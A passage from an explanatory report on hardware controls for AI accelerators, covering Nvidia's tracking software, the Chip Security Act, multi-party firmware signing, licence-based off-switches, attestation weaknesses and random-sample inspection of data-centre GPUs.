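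Nvidia has since accepted monitoring. Its Fleet Intelligence software runs on customers' servers and reports where their GPUs are and how they are performing, but it can't disable them. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling while operators could decline to install it. In November 2026 Nvidia required it of new cloud partners in Southeast Asia, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). On 30 November the company extended the requirement to all non-US neoclouds, firms that specialise in renting out accelerators (date: TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing it, according to TechRadar's *Buying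 Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The exporting state, which for Nvidia is the United States, wants some control over chips after they leave the country. It has legal power over the manufacturer, so it might be able to make the manufacturer sign new firmware without holding the signing key itself. Other countries would then have to trust the US government not to lift the rule for American companies or use it to cut off foreign ones.

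China has already raised the second worry. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely, and it demanded documentation. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Nvidia denied this, and did so again in Reber's post.

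An importing state can't verify a denial, because most of the firmware is closed. An encrypted-only rule would give it more reason for suspicion. If only a foreign company could approve guards, Chinese accelerators would depend on that company whenever a guard needed replacing. An importing state would want a veto over new restrictions, and probably a way to keep its machines running during a dispute.

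The owner also has a fair claim to protection against someone disabling $480 million of hardware by mistake or for political reasons. But an owner who could sign firmware alone would sign a version without the rule, so the owner can have at most a share in the decision.

### The Chip Security Act

The US bill closest to this subject is the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop buyers abroad from passing AI chips on to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Huizenga, gives the vote as 42–0 in *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*.

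Supporters then tried to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July, an article reproduced in Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the bill would include the act. By November it did, although the Trump administration had not endorsed the act (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the act in the final package, according to unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, so the act was not yet law.

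*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered in June, would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be a location check that measures how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server. It could also be an audit of the customer's site or a regular declaration by a reliable company, neither of which requires changing the chip.

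Huizenga's text also rules out reading the act as directing the department to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as kill switches and geofencing (a restriction on where a chip will work). It rules out reading the act as directing the department to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or to apply the act to chips inside the United States.

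An accelerator that won't work without a guard, and trains more slowly because of encryption, surely has less functionality. The June text therefore doesn't direct the department to impose an encrypted-only rule, but it doesn't forbid one either, and it leaves the department's other export-control powers intact. Starting two years after enactment, the department would also have to study ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use. It could then require stronger mechanisms, though the same limits would apply to what the act directs. Eastland's sources describe the later changes to the bill as minimal, but the final wording of these limits would matter a lot to anyone hoping to build on the act.

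According to TweakTown, a US lawmaker proposed a stricter control in 2025 that would combine location checks with restrictions on whether a chip will boot. This is closer to an encrypted-only rule, because the chip itself would refuse to boot.

### Approval by k of n signers

So that no single party can approve an update alone, Petrie and Aarne propose that a guard accept one only if at least k out of n named parties have signed it. Their sample code hashes the firmware file, then goes through the attached signatures, skipping any from a party that isn't on the device's list and any repeats from the same party. It checks the rest against the parties' public keys and accepts the update as soon as it has counted k valid signatures.

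For the accelerator's own firmware, the five signers might be the manufacturer, a US agency, a Chinese agency, an international inspectorate and an association of data-centre owners, with any three enough to approve a release. The US government could pressure the manufacturer into signing a release without the encrypted-only rule, but the manufacturer and the US agency would still need a third signer. A thief would also need three keys instead of one.

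Requiring more signatures makes the rule harder to lift, but it also makes flaws harder to repair. If k of n signers must approve a change, any k can lift the rule and any n − k + 1 can block a repair. In the last column, each signer is assumed to have a 90% chance of reviewing and signing an urgent repair within a week, independently of the others.

| Threshold | Signers needed to lift the rule | Refusals that block a repair | Chance of approval within a week |
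|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | Over 99.99% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 59% |

The signers wouldn't really decide independently, so requiring three of five signatures is worse than it looks in the table. Suppose researchers find that release 2 lets some plaintext through, and the manufacturer writes a repair, release 3, within days. The manufacturer and the inspectorate sign it. The Chinese agency suspects that the hurried update hides a remote off-switch, the US agency holds out for a concession in another dispute, and the owners' association wants a month of testing because an earlier update broke some machines. Release 3 has only two of the three signatures it needs, so every accelerator rejects it. The machines keep running release 2, and an owner who knows about the flaw can use it while the argument lasts.

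An accelerator can't distinguish an urgent repair from a release that quietly lifts the rule, since both are signed files, so a lower threshold for repairs would let either through. It can check whether a number lies within a range, and Petrie and Aarne suggest using this. Whole-system updates might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a settings file within limits that the signers had agreed in advance. Two signers could then turn off an optional feature that contained a flaw, much as Cisco disabled the faulty recovery mode in its Tegra-based products. Fixing a flaw in code that the accelerator can't run without would still need a third signature.

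Updates can also change the list of signers. If three signatures are enough for that, three signers acting together can remove the other two, so changes to the list should probably require more than three signatures.

Three signers could also secretly approve a firmware release that lacks the rule and install it only on their own accelerators. A signature proves that a party signed an update, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving a party did not sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its private key.

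Petrie and Aarne designed this scheme for the guard's firmware, which engineers can write from scratch. Extending it to the accelerator is harder because, on current Nvidia GPUs, the boot chain appears to require only Nvidia's signature. Nvidia could add firmware that counts the other parties' signatures, but it could later sign a release without that code. A three-of-five rule that Nvidia couldn't remove would have to be in the permanent code that starts first. Nvidia could instead split its private key into five shares, any three of which could produce a normal signature. This would work on existing chips, but the other parties would have to trust that Nvidia hadn't kept a complete copy of the key.

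### Licences that require a minimum version

Owners still have to install a repair after all five parties sign it. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough when a guard only certifies how its owner has used an accelerator, since each certificate shows which rules applied. They suggest enforcing new rules by requiring the accelerator to get a fresh licence from time to time. Each licence is a signed message that names the lowest firmware version allowed. The guard stops the accelerator if its latest licence has expired or its firmware is below that version.

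The licence period limits how long an owner can put off a repair:

D = R + T

The longest an accelerator can go on running the flawed release is D = R + T, where R is the time it takes to write and approve the repair and T is the licence period. An owner who renewed just before the repair came out can wait for almost all of T. If the repair takes 14 days to write and approve and licences last 90 days, the delay is at most 104 days. Weekly licences reduce it to 21. Shortening the period further achieves little, because most of the delay then comes from writing and approving the repair. AMD's target date for repairing its newest servers came about seven months after Google reported the signature flaw, and daily licences wouldn't have sped up that repair.

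Short licence periods are a burden for operators, especially those who keep their machines off the internet. But the licence can arrive by any route, including on a technician's memory stick. Petrie and Aarne also suggest data diodes, which let data into a building but physically can't let any out.

The accelerator or guard needs its own reliable way to measure the period. If it counts cycles of work instead of time, an owner can leave some machines idle and save their unused allowance until after a new rule arrives. Usage reports might reveal this.

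Licences don't replace the anti-rollback fuse, because if the accelerator accepted an older release that doesn't check for a licence, that release would run indefinitely.

Licences also change what happens when signers disagree. An accelerator keeps running its current firmware if they refuse to approve an update, but it stops working if they refuse to issue a licence. The risk of a shutdown would put pressure on an owner who was content to keep a flawed release, but it also amounts to the kill switch that China and Nvidia object to. Three hostile signers out of five could shut down a country's accelerators by withholding licences.

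A guaranteed minimum level of performance could make this less threatening. Petrie and Aarne describe a basic version of the rules that slows the accelerator down but that nobody can revoke, so an owner who loses a licence still has a usable machine. The minimum is difficult to set, because losing a licence would have little effect if the accelerator stayed too fast, and the guarantee would hardly be worth having if it became too slow. Signers also couldn't repair a flaw in the basic version without the owner's cooperation. The basic version would need an exemption from the anti-rollback test, because the owner has a right to go back to it.

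### Firmware, fuse or fixed logic

The more permanently a designer builds in the refusal, the fewer people can remove it or repair it.

| Where the refusal is | Who can remove it | Can anyone repair a flaw? | How soon could it be in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updatable firmware | Whoever controls enough signing keys | Yes, once owners install the update | Soonest, and possibly on accelerators already sold |
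| One-way fuse | Nobody, if a fixed circuit reads the fuse; the signers, if firmware reads it | Only in firmware that reads the fuse | Sooner if the chip already has a suitable fuse; otherwise in new chips |
| Fixed logic | Nobody, short of altering the chip physically | No, except by replacing the chip | 3.7 to 7.9 years before it displaces older chips |

A blown fuse is permanent, but if firmware reads the fuse and then decides whether to allow plaintext, a later signed release can ignore it. The fuse limits whoever signs the firmware only if it directly controls a circuit, such as one that disconnects the plaintext path inside the port. Unlike fixed logic, a fuse lets one chip design serve two markets. A manufacturer could blow the fuse in accelerators sold under an agreement and leave it intact in the rest.

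Petrie and Aarne's estimate for integrated hardware adds two periods. They guess that a manufacturer would need one to four years to add the feature to all its leading designs. A further 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before the older generation was no longer useful for frontier development, based on an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI of how fast newer Nvidia chips have outgrown older ones:

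1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years, and 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

If a manufacturer began at the start of 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, because the old chips would remain a significant share of the total for longer. Owners could also keep using the old chips for smaller models.

Firmware avoids most of this wait, but only for links the chips can already encrypt. On the H100, that is the host link but not NVLink.

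### Off-switches built into the computation

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* takes the fixed-logic approach further by controlling the arithmetic instead of the links. Each of its thousands of security blocks performs a small job that the chip can't do without, such as an addition or the choice of which way to send a packet. The block does the job only while it has a positive usage allowance:

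1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key wired permanently into its circuits, then increases the allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops doing its job.

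A licence can't be reused, because the block requires a new number each time. The authoriser never has to send an "off" signal, which might not reach a smuggled chip in a shielded room. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

With this design, an owner who removes the guard and connects a plaintext link still needs licences. But the blocks don't examine the links or the work, so a licensed accelerator would run a forbidden job for anyone. The authoriser would have to demand evidence that the guard was in place before issuing the next licence. Even then, the owner could cheat until the current allowance ran out, whereas an accelerator that refuses plaintext would block the link immediately.

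*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100, although Ansari doubts that blocks so small have room for enough protection. Issuing the licences would also be a big job. The paper's own example has a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences a day per block, which comes to

10⁶ × 1,000 × 2 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 23,000 licences a second.

Computers can handle that, but the service would have to run almost without interruption. The paper suggests licences that last for days to allow for network failures. Because the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, an accelerator that lost power during such a failure would stay off until the service returned.

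The permanent public keys prevent the owner and the manufacturer from changing who authorises use. But they commit the chip to arrangements made before its manufacture, even if a signatory leaves the agreement or a new country wants to join. Thieves who obtained an authorisation key could issue unlimited licences, and nobody could replace the matching public key on the chips. The paper recommends using different keys for different batches to limit the damage, and requiring a quorum of several parties for every use. If somebody destroyed every copy of the authorisation keys, all the chips would stop working permanently, so the paper also recommends keeping backups in several places.

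It makes the rule harder to change without authorisation, but leaves open who should authorise changes. Possibilities include domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement.

### A fixed refusal with updatable authentication

A designer could fix the simplest part of the rule in hardware and leave the rest to updatable firmware. A small circuit in each port would drop working data that lacked a valid tag and hold the arithmetic units in reset until the encrypted link was open. The circuit would still let through the plaintext messages and firmware that the accelerator needs at start-up. The updatable firmware would handle the key exchange and set which guards to trust and which algorithms to use, so that the people who sign updates could replace an algorithm that quantum computers had broken.

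This hybrid handles careless mistakes well. When Nvidia accidentally released a driver without part of its mining limiter, affected cards ran at full speed. An accelerator with the fixed circuit would instead keep the link closed if a release left out the authentication code. The circuit would also block plaintext if an administrator chose it in the settings or an old release allowed it.

Fixing the refusal in hardware does much less against a signer who wants to lift the rule. The signer can release authentication code that accepts any peer, and the fixed circuit will then let through encrypted traffic from the owner's own server. An attacker who finds a bug in the authentication firmware can get the same result. Three signers could approve a repair for the bug, but the hardware refusal wouldn't have prevented the attack.

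Limiting the signer as well would require a permanent signature check. The security processor's permanent code could require three of five signatures before running the authentication firmware, and the hardware could allow only that firmware to load keys into the ports. Nvidia could still update everything else by itself, so ordinary repairs would stay quick. However, checking signatures is much more complicated than dropping packets, and a mistake in the permanent code could be impossible to repair, as it was on the Tegra.

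The fixed circuit might have a flaw too, such as a forgotten debugging path that carries data around it. Designers can prepare for this by letting firmware add restrictions but never remove them:

link open = (fixed circuit allows it) AND (firmware allows it)

Firmware could then block the forgotten path if it had some control over that path, but no firmware release could open a link that the circuit blocked.

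The policy can change even if the firmware's refusal of unencrypted links is permanent. If the parties ended their agreement, they could update the guards to let all work through, without changing any accelerator's firmware. Owners would still have to buy guards and put up with the slower links. Three signers could free old accelerators completely by approving one last guard identity and publishing its private key, so that any server could pass as an approved guard.

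The fixed circuit can't be added to accelerators already in data centres. On those chips, firmware would have to enforce the rule, and Nvidia could sign replacement firmware on its own unless it first shared control of the signing key.

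## How could an outsider check that accelerators still refuse unencrypted links?

Even if several parties share the signing key, each will want evidence that the accelerators in someone else's data centre still follow the encrypted-only rule. An inspector can ask an accelerator for a signed report on its identity, firmware and settings, which is called attestation. The inspector can also connect the accelerator to an ordinary server and see whether the accelerator works. Nvidia's GPUs already produce signed reports, but Nvidia's software for verifying them does not directly check that the GPU refuses plaintext.

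### Attestation on an H100

Gu and colleagues traced how a verifier, such as software in a tenant's virtual machine, checks an H100:

1. The verifier collects five certificates that link the GPU's signing key to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of the topmost certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
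2. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh random number.
3. The GPU puts this number in a report with 64 measurement records, each containing a hash of something like a piece of firmware or a group of settings. It adds information that identifies the driver and firmware versions, then signs the report.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number. A recording of an earlier report would contain the wrong number.
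5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference manifests for those versions. These are signed files that list the values each measurement may have.

If Mᵢ is a measurement and Rᵢ is the set of values that Nvidia allows for it, the GPU passes when

Mᵢ ∈ Rᵢ for every record i that the verifier compares.

Nvidia issues the certificates, runs the revocation service and writes the reference values, so a Chinese regulator who used this system would be relying on Nvidia's own data to check Nvidia's chips.

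### Do any of Nvidia's claims cover refusal?

Nvidia's software returns its results as a list of "claims". Version 3.0 of Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 claims for each GPU, and the table covers the most relevant ones.

| Claim | What a good result means | What an owner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Random number matches | The GPU signed the report after the verifier's request | Restart the GPU with other settings afterwards |
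| Signature and certificates are valid | The signing key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU | Connect that GPU to anything |
| Secure boot is on | The GPU checks firmware signatures | Run any signed release that the GPU accepts |
| Debugging is off | Nobody can use the debugging facilities | Use the ordinary links |
| Firmware version matches | The verifier has the right manifest for this version | Run an old version that has its own manifest |
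| Measurements match | The firmware and measured settings have values that Nvidia allows | Choose any of the allowed settings |

A regulator would also have to compare the reported version with a required minimum, because the version match doesn't mean that the firmware is recent.

None of the 31 claims covers whether a link is encrypted or whether the GPU would refuse plaintext. The closest is an optional list of the GPU's physical connections to NVLink switches. The measurements may contain some indirect evidence, since they include the state of the PCIe firewall. A regulator needs to know that the accelerator *cannot* accept plaintext. Even a clear statement that encryption was on would not establish this, because an H100's owner can turn encryption off at the next reset.

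The existing claims could prove this indirectly if Nvidia released firmware that refused plaintext under every setting. A regulator who had verified that behavior would need only the version and a measurement match to know that a particular GPU was running the release. The regulator still wouldn't know whether the owner could go back to an older release, because the claims don't include the minimum version recorded in the fuses.

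A new claim for an encrypted-only accelerator would therefore need to state:

- for each link, whether any mode or setting lets working data through unencrypted;
- who can change this: the owner, the holders of the signing keys, or nobody;
- a hash of the list of approved guards;
- the lowest firmware version that the fuses allow;
- how many times the accelerator has restarted.

The accelerator's security processor should read these facts directly from the ports and fuses. If it relied on a setting supplied by the driver, an owner could rewrite the driver and have the processor sign a false claim.

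### What a valid report can miss

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". That suits a tenant, who checks the GPU and then sends it a secret model. A regulator needs to know what firmware the accelerator is running over a longer period. The random number proves the signature is fresh, but the firmware measurements may date from start-up. An owner could also restart the accelerator with different firmware an hour after the check.

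Repeated requests at unpredictable times would make this risky. If an owner runs an accelerator on non-compliant firmware for a tenth of the time, 30 random requests catch it at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

This works only if the accelerator has to answer faster than the owner can restart it, and if the regulator investigates missing answers. The restart count in the new claim would also help, because a verifier could see that the accelerator had restarted between two good reports.

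A matching measurement identifies the firmware but doesn't show that it has no flaws. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a missing check in the genuine firmware of AMD's security processor. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a hostile host could use this flaw to forge attestation reports without physical access to the hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD has prepared firmware updates, and a regulator would have to stop accepting the older versions.

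Accelerators can also fail attestation when nobody has tampered with them. Hopper GPUs can permanently disable faulty memory channels by burning fuses, which changes their measurements. Nvidia warns in an advisory that drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so a repaired GPU may fail. In a fleet of 16,000, inspectors who treated every mismatch as cheating would soon accuse an owner because of a memory repair. Knowing which of the 64 records failed would help. Version 1.0 of Nvidia's claims included that information, but the list for version 3.0 doesn't.

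Attestation also depends on the device's private key remaining secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that if a chip reports its own location, someone who extracts its key can report any location they like. They could also use a stolen key to sign a false statement that an accelerator refuses unencrypted links. Every Nvidia GPU has its own identity key, so faking reports for 1,000 accelerators would normally take 1,000 stolen keys. A thief who obtained one of the keys that Nvidia uses to certify devices could fake all 1,000 reports with that key alone. Nvidia can revoke certificates, but somebody has to notice the theft first.

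An owner may not need to steal a key if they can relay a genuine report from one machine as if it came from another. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that Nvidia's GPU reports are not tied to the virtual machine the GPU serves. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that a group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to a network connection, and that none prevented this kind of relay.

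Relaying is less useful against a regulator with a list of every accelerator's identity, because one compliant accelerator can't produce reports under the identities of the others. But a report sent over the internet doesn't show where the accelerator is or what it is connected to. To check a particular machine on site, an inspector should connect to it directly and compare its identity with the list.

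### Physical attacks on attestation

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that in October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. These include attestation keys that also help undermine Nvidia's GPU protection. AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for the product. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel likewise kept its existing statement that such attacks are out of scope. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to GPUs.

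In September 2026, SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reported another physical attack that could forge attestation on Intel systems. Intel and AMD again placed it outside their threat models.

That may be acceptable for cloud customers, who can choose a provider with good locks and vetted staff, but not when the owner is the adversary. The keys extracted in 2025 came from the protected environments of server processors, so a guard processor or an inspector would be safer checking the accelerator directly than relying on the host processor's report about it. The accelerator's own key would then need protection against an owner who can take the chip to a laboratory.

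*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, distinguishes proof of which software is running from a statement about who controls the hardware and whether it is protected from tampering. Current attestation provides the first, but for the second a regulator would need something like a sealed enclosure, a camera or an inspector.

### Testing an accelerator directly

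An inspector can also test the refusal itself. They pick an accelerator, confirm its identity, and connect it to a test server that they brought with them. One plaintext job is not enough, because an accelerator that accepts encrypted traffic from anybody would refuse it and pass. The inspector needs at least four tests:

| What the inspector connects | Correct result |
|---|---|
| An approved guard | The job runs |
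| An ordinary server that sends plaintext | No work runs |
| A server that encrypts but isn't an approved guard | No work runs |
| An approved guard, followed by plaintext on the open link | The accelerator drops the plaintext and closes the link |

The first test shows that the accelerator and the test equipment work. Without it, an inspector could mistake a broken cable for compliance. The inspector should repeat the other three tests on every link that can carry working data, after each kind of reset, in recovery mode, and with the owner's settings changed. An H100 would fail the plaintext test today if the inspector switched off its encryption mode.

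An accelerator could run a job and withhold the answer, so the lack of an answer doesn't prove that no work ran. The inspector should therefore send a job that would take several minutes and measure the chip's power consumption, because a long job at full load would be easy to detect from the power reading.

An inspector can't reach a link inside a secure enclosure without breaking the seal, but the guard inside could run the test instead. It already sits on the link, so it could occasionally send an unencrypted job, confirm that the accelerator refuses it, and sign the result. Each test would interrupt the owner's work, because the accelerator closes the link after a failure, but the guard could wait for a scheduled restart. It could test every accelerator except those whose owner had already removed the guard.

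Passing a test proves only that the accelerator refused the test messages under the test conditions. Altered firmware could detect the test and refuse plaintext until it ended, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and cut their emissions during them. It might accept plaintext only after receiving a secret 128-bit number, and no inspector could find that number by trial and error. An owner with enough warning could also reinstall the approved firmware before the inspector arrived.

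Attestation and direct testing cover some of each other's gaps. A laboratory could spend months examining one accelerator and its firmware's source code for hidden triggers and ordinary bugs. Attestation could then show that thousands of other accelerators were running the same firmware, and short tests on a random sample could catch devices whose reports were false.

The laboratory's result applies to the other chips only if their circuits are the same. Baker and colleagues list determining whether a scan of a finished chip matches its design files as an open research problem. Until that problem is solved, a state that distrusts the manufacturer can't rule out a secret trigger in the silicon, whatever the firmware measurements show.

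### How many accelerators to test

Inspectors can't connect a test server to all 16,000 accelerators in a large cluster, but a random sample works here as it does for broken seals. If a fraction f of the accelerators accept plaintext, the chance that n checks find at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share altered (f) | Number altered out of 16,000 | Checks for about a 95% chance of finding one |
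|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 59 |
| 1% | 160 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 3,000 |

For small f, the number of checks is roughly 3 ÷ f. This number hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so sampling is attractive for large fleets. The formula treats the checks as independent, and inspectors who never test the same accelerator twice need slightly fewer.

The fraction of altered accelerators that matters depends on the rule that the guards enforce. In a cluster of 16,000 H100s, 1% is 160 accelerators, which would need about 25 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40% of their peak rate. Among 4 million H100s, 1% is 40,000, which could do it in about five weeks. Inspectors should therefore start from the number of altered accelerators that would worry them. If that number were 16,000 among 4 million, or 0.4%, they would need to check about 750 accelerators, chosen at random from the whole fleet, to have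 a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been altered.

These figures rest on three assumptions, and an owner will attack whichever is weakest.

Accelerators must be chosen for testing at random, in a way the owner can't predict or influence. Inspectors therefore can't simply skip a chosen accelerator because the owner says it is under repair. Testing every accelerator in a server saves time, but it is less likely to detect cheating if the owner has altered complete servers. All eight accelerators in a server then give the same result, so testing 304 accelerators in 38 servers is only as informative as testing 38 individually chosen accelerators. At f = 1%, the chance of finding an altered accelerator is 32%, compared with 95% if all 304 are chosen individually.

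**The test detects every altered accelerator it meets.** If it detects only a share d of them, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − d × f)ⁿ.

With d = 50% and f = 1%, 300 checks give a 78% chance, and getting back to 95% takes about 600. More checks can make up for a mediocre test, but not for one that a hidden trigger defeats every time, because d is then zero.

If each test takes an hour, five teams working eight-hour days need seven and a half days to test 300 accelerators. An owner who can update firmware over the network could restore the approved version on every accelerator during the first morning. Direct tests are therefore better at finding changes that take time to undo, such as altered hardware. For firmware, the regulator would do better to send every accelerator an attestation request, with a short deadline, before the inspectors announce themselves.

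Random inspection depends on a complete inventory, because an accelerator that isn't on the list can't be selected for testing. If an owner declares 16,000 compliant accelerators and keeps another 1,000 elsewhere, inspectors will find nothing wrong however many of the declared ones they test. Baker and colleagues therefore treat hidden data centres, and large scattered collections of chips, as a separate verification problem.

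Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves instead of searching for secret buildings. A regulator could start listing chips at the factories that make them, or start from declarations that inspectors confirm by counting the chips. Inspectors could then install cameras to check that declared chips stay in place. The list may also have to include small sites, because better distributed training could let several groups of about 5,000 chips work on one large training run.
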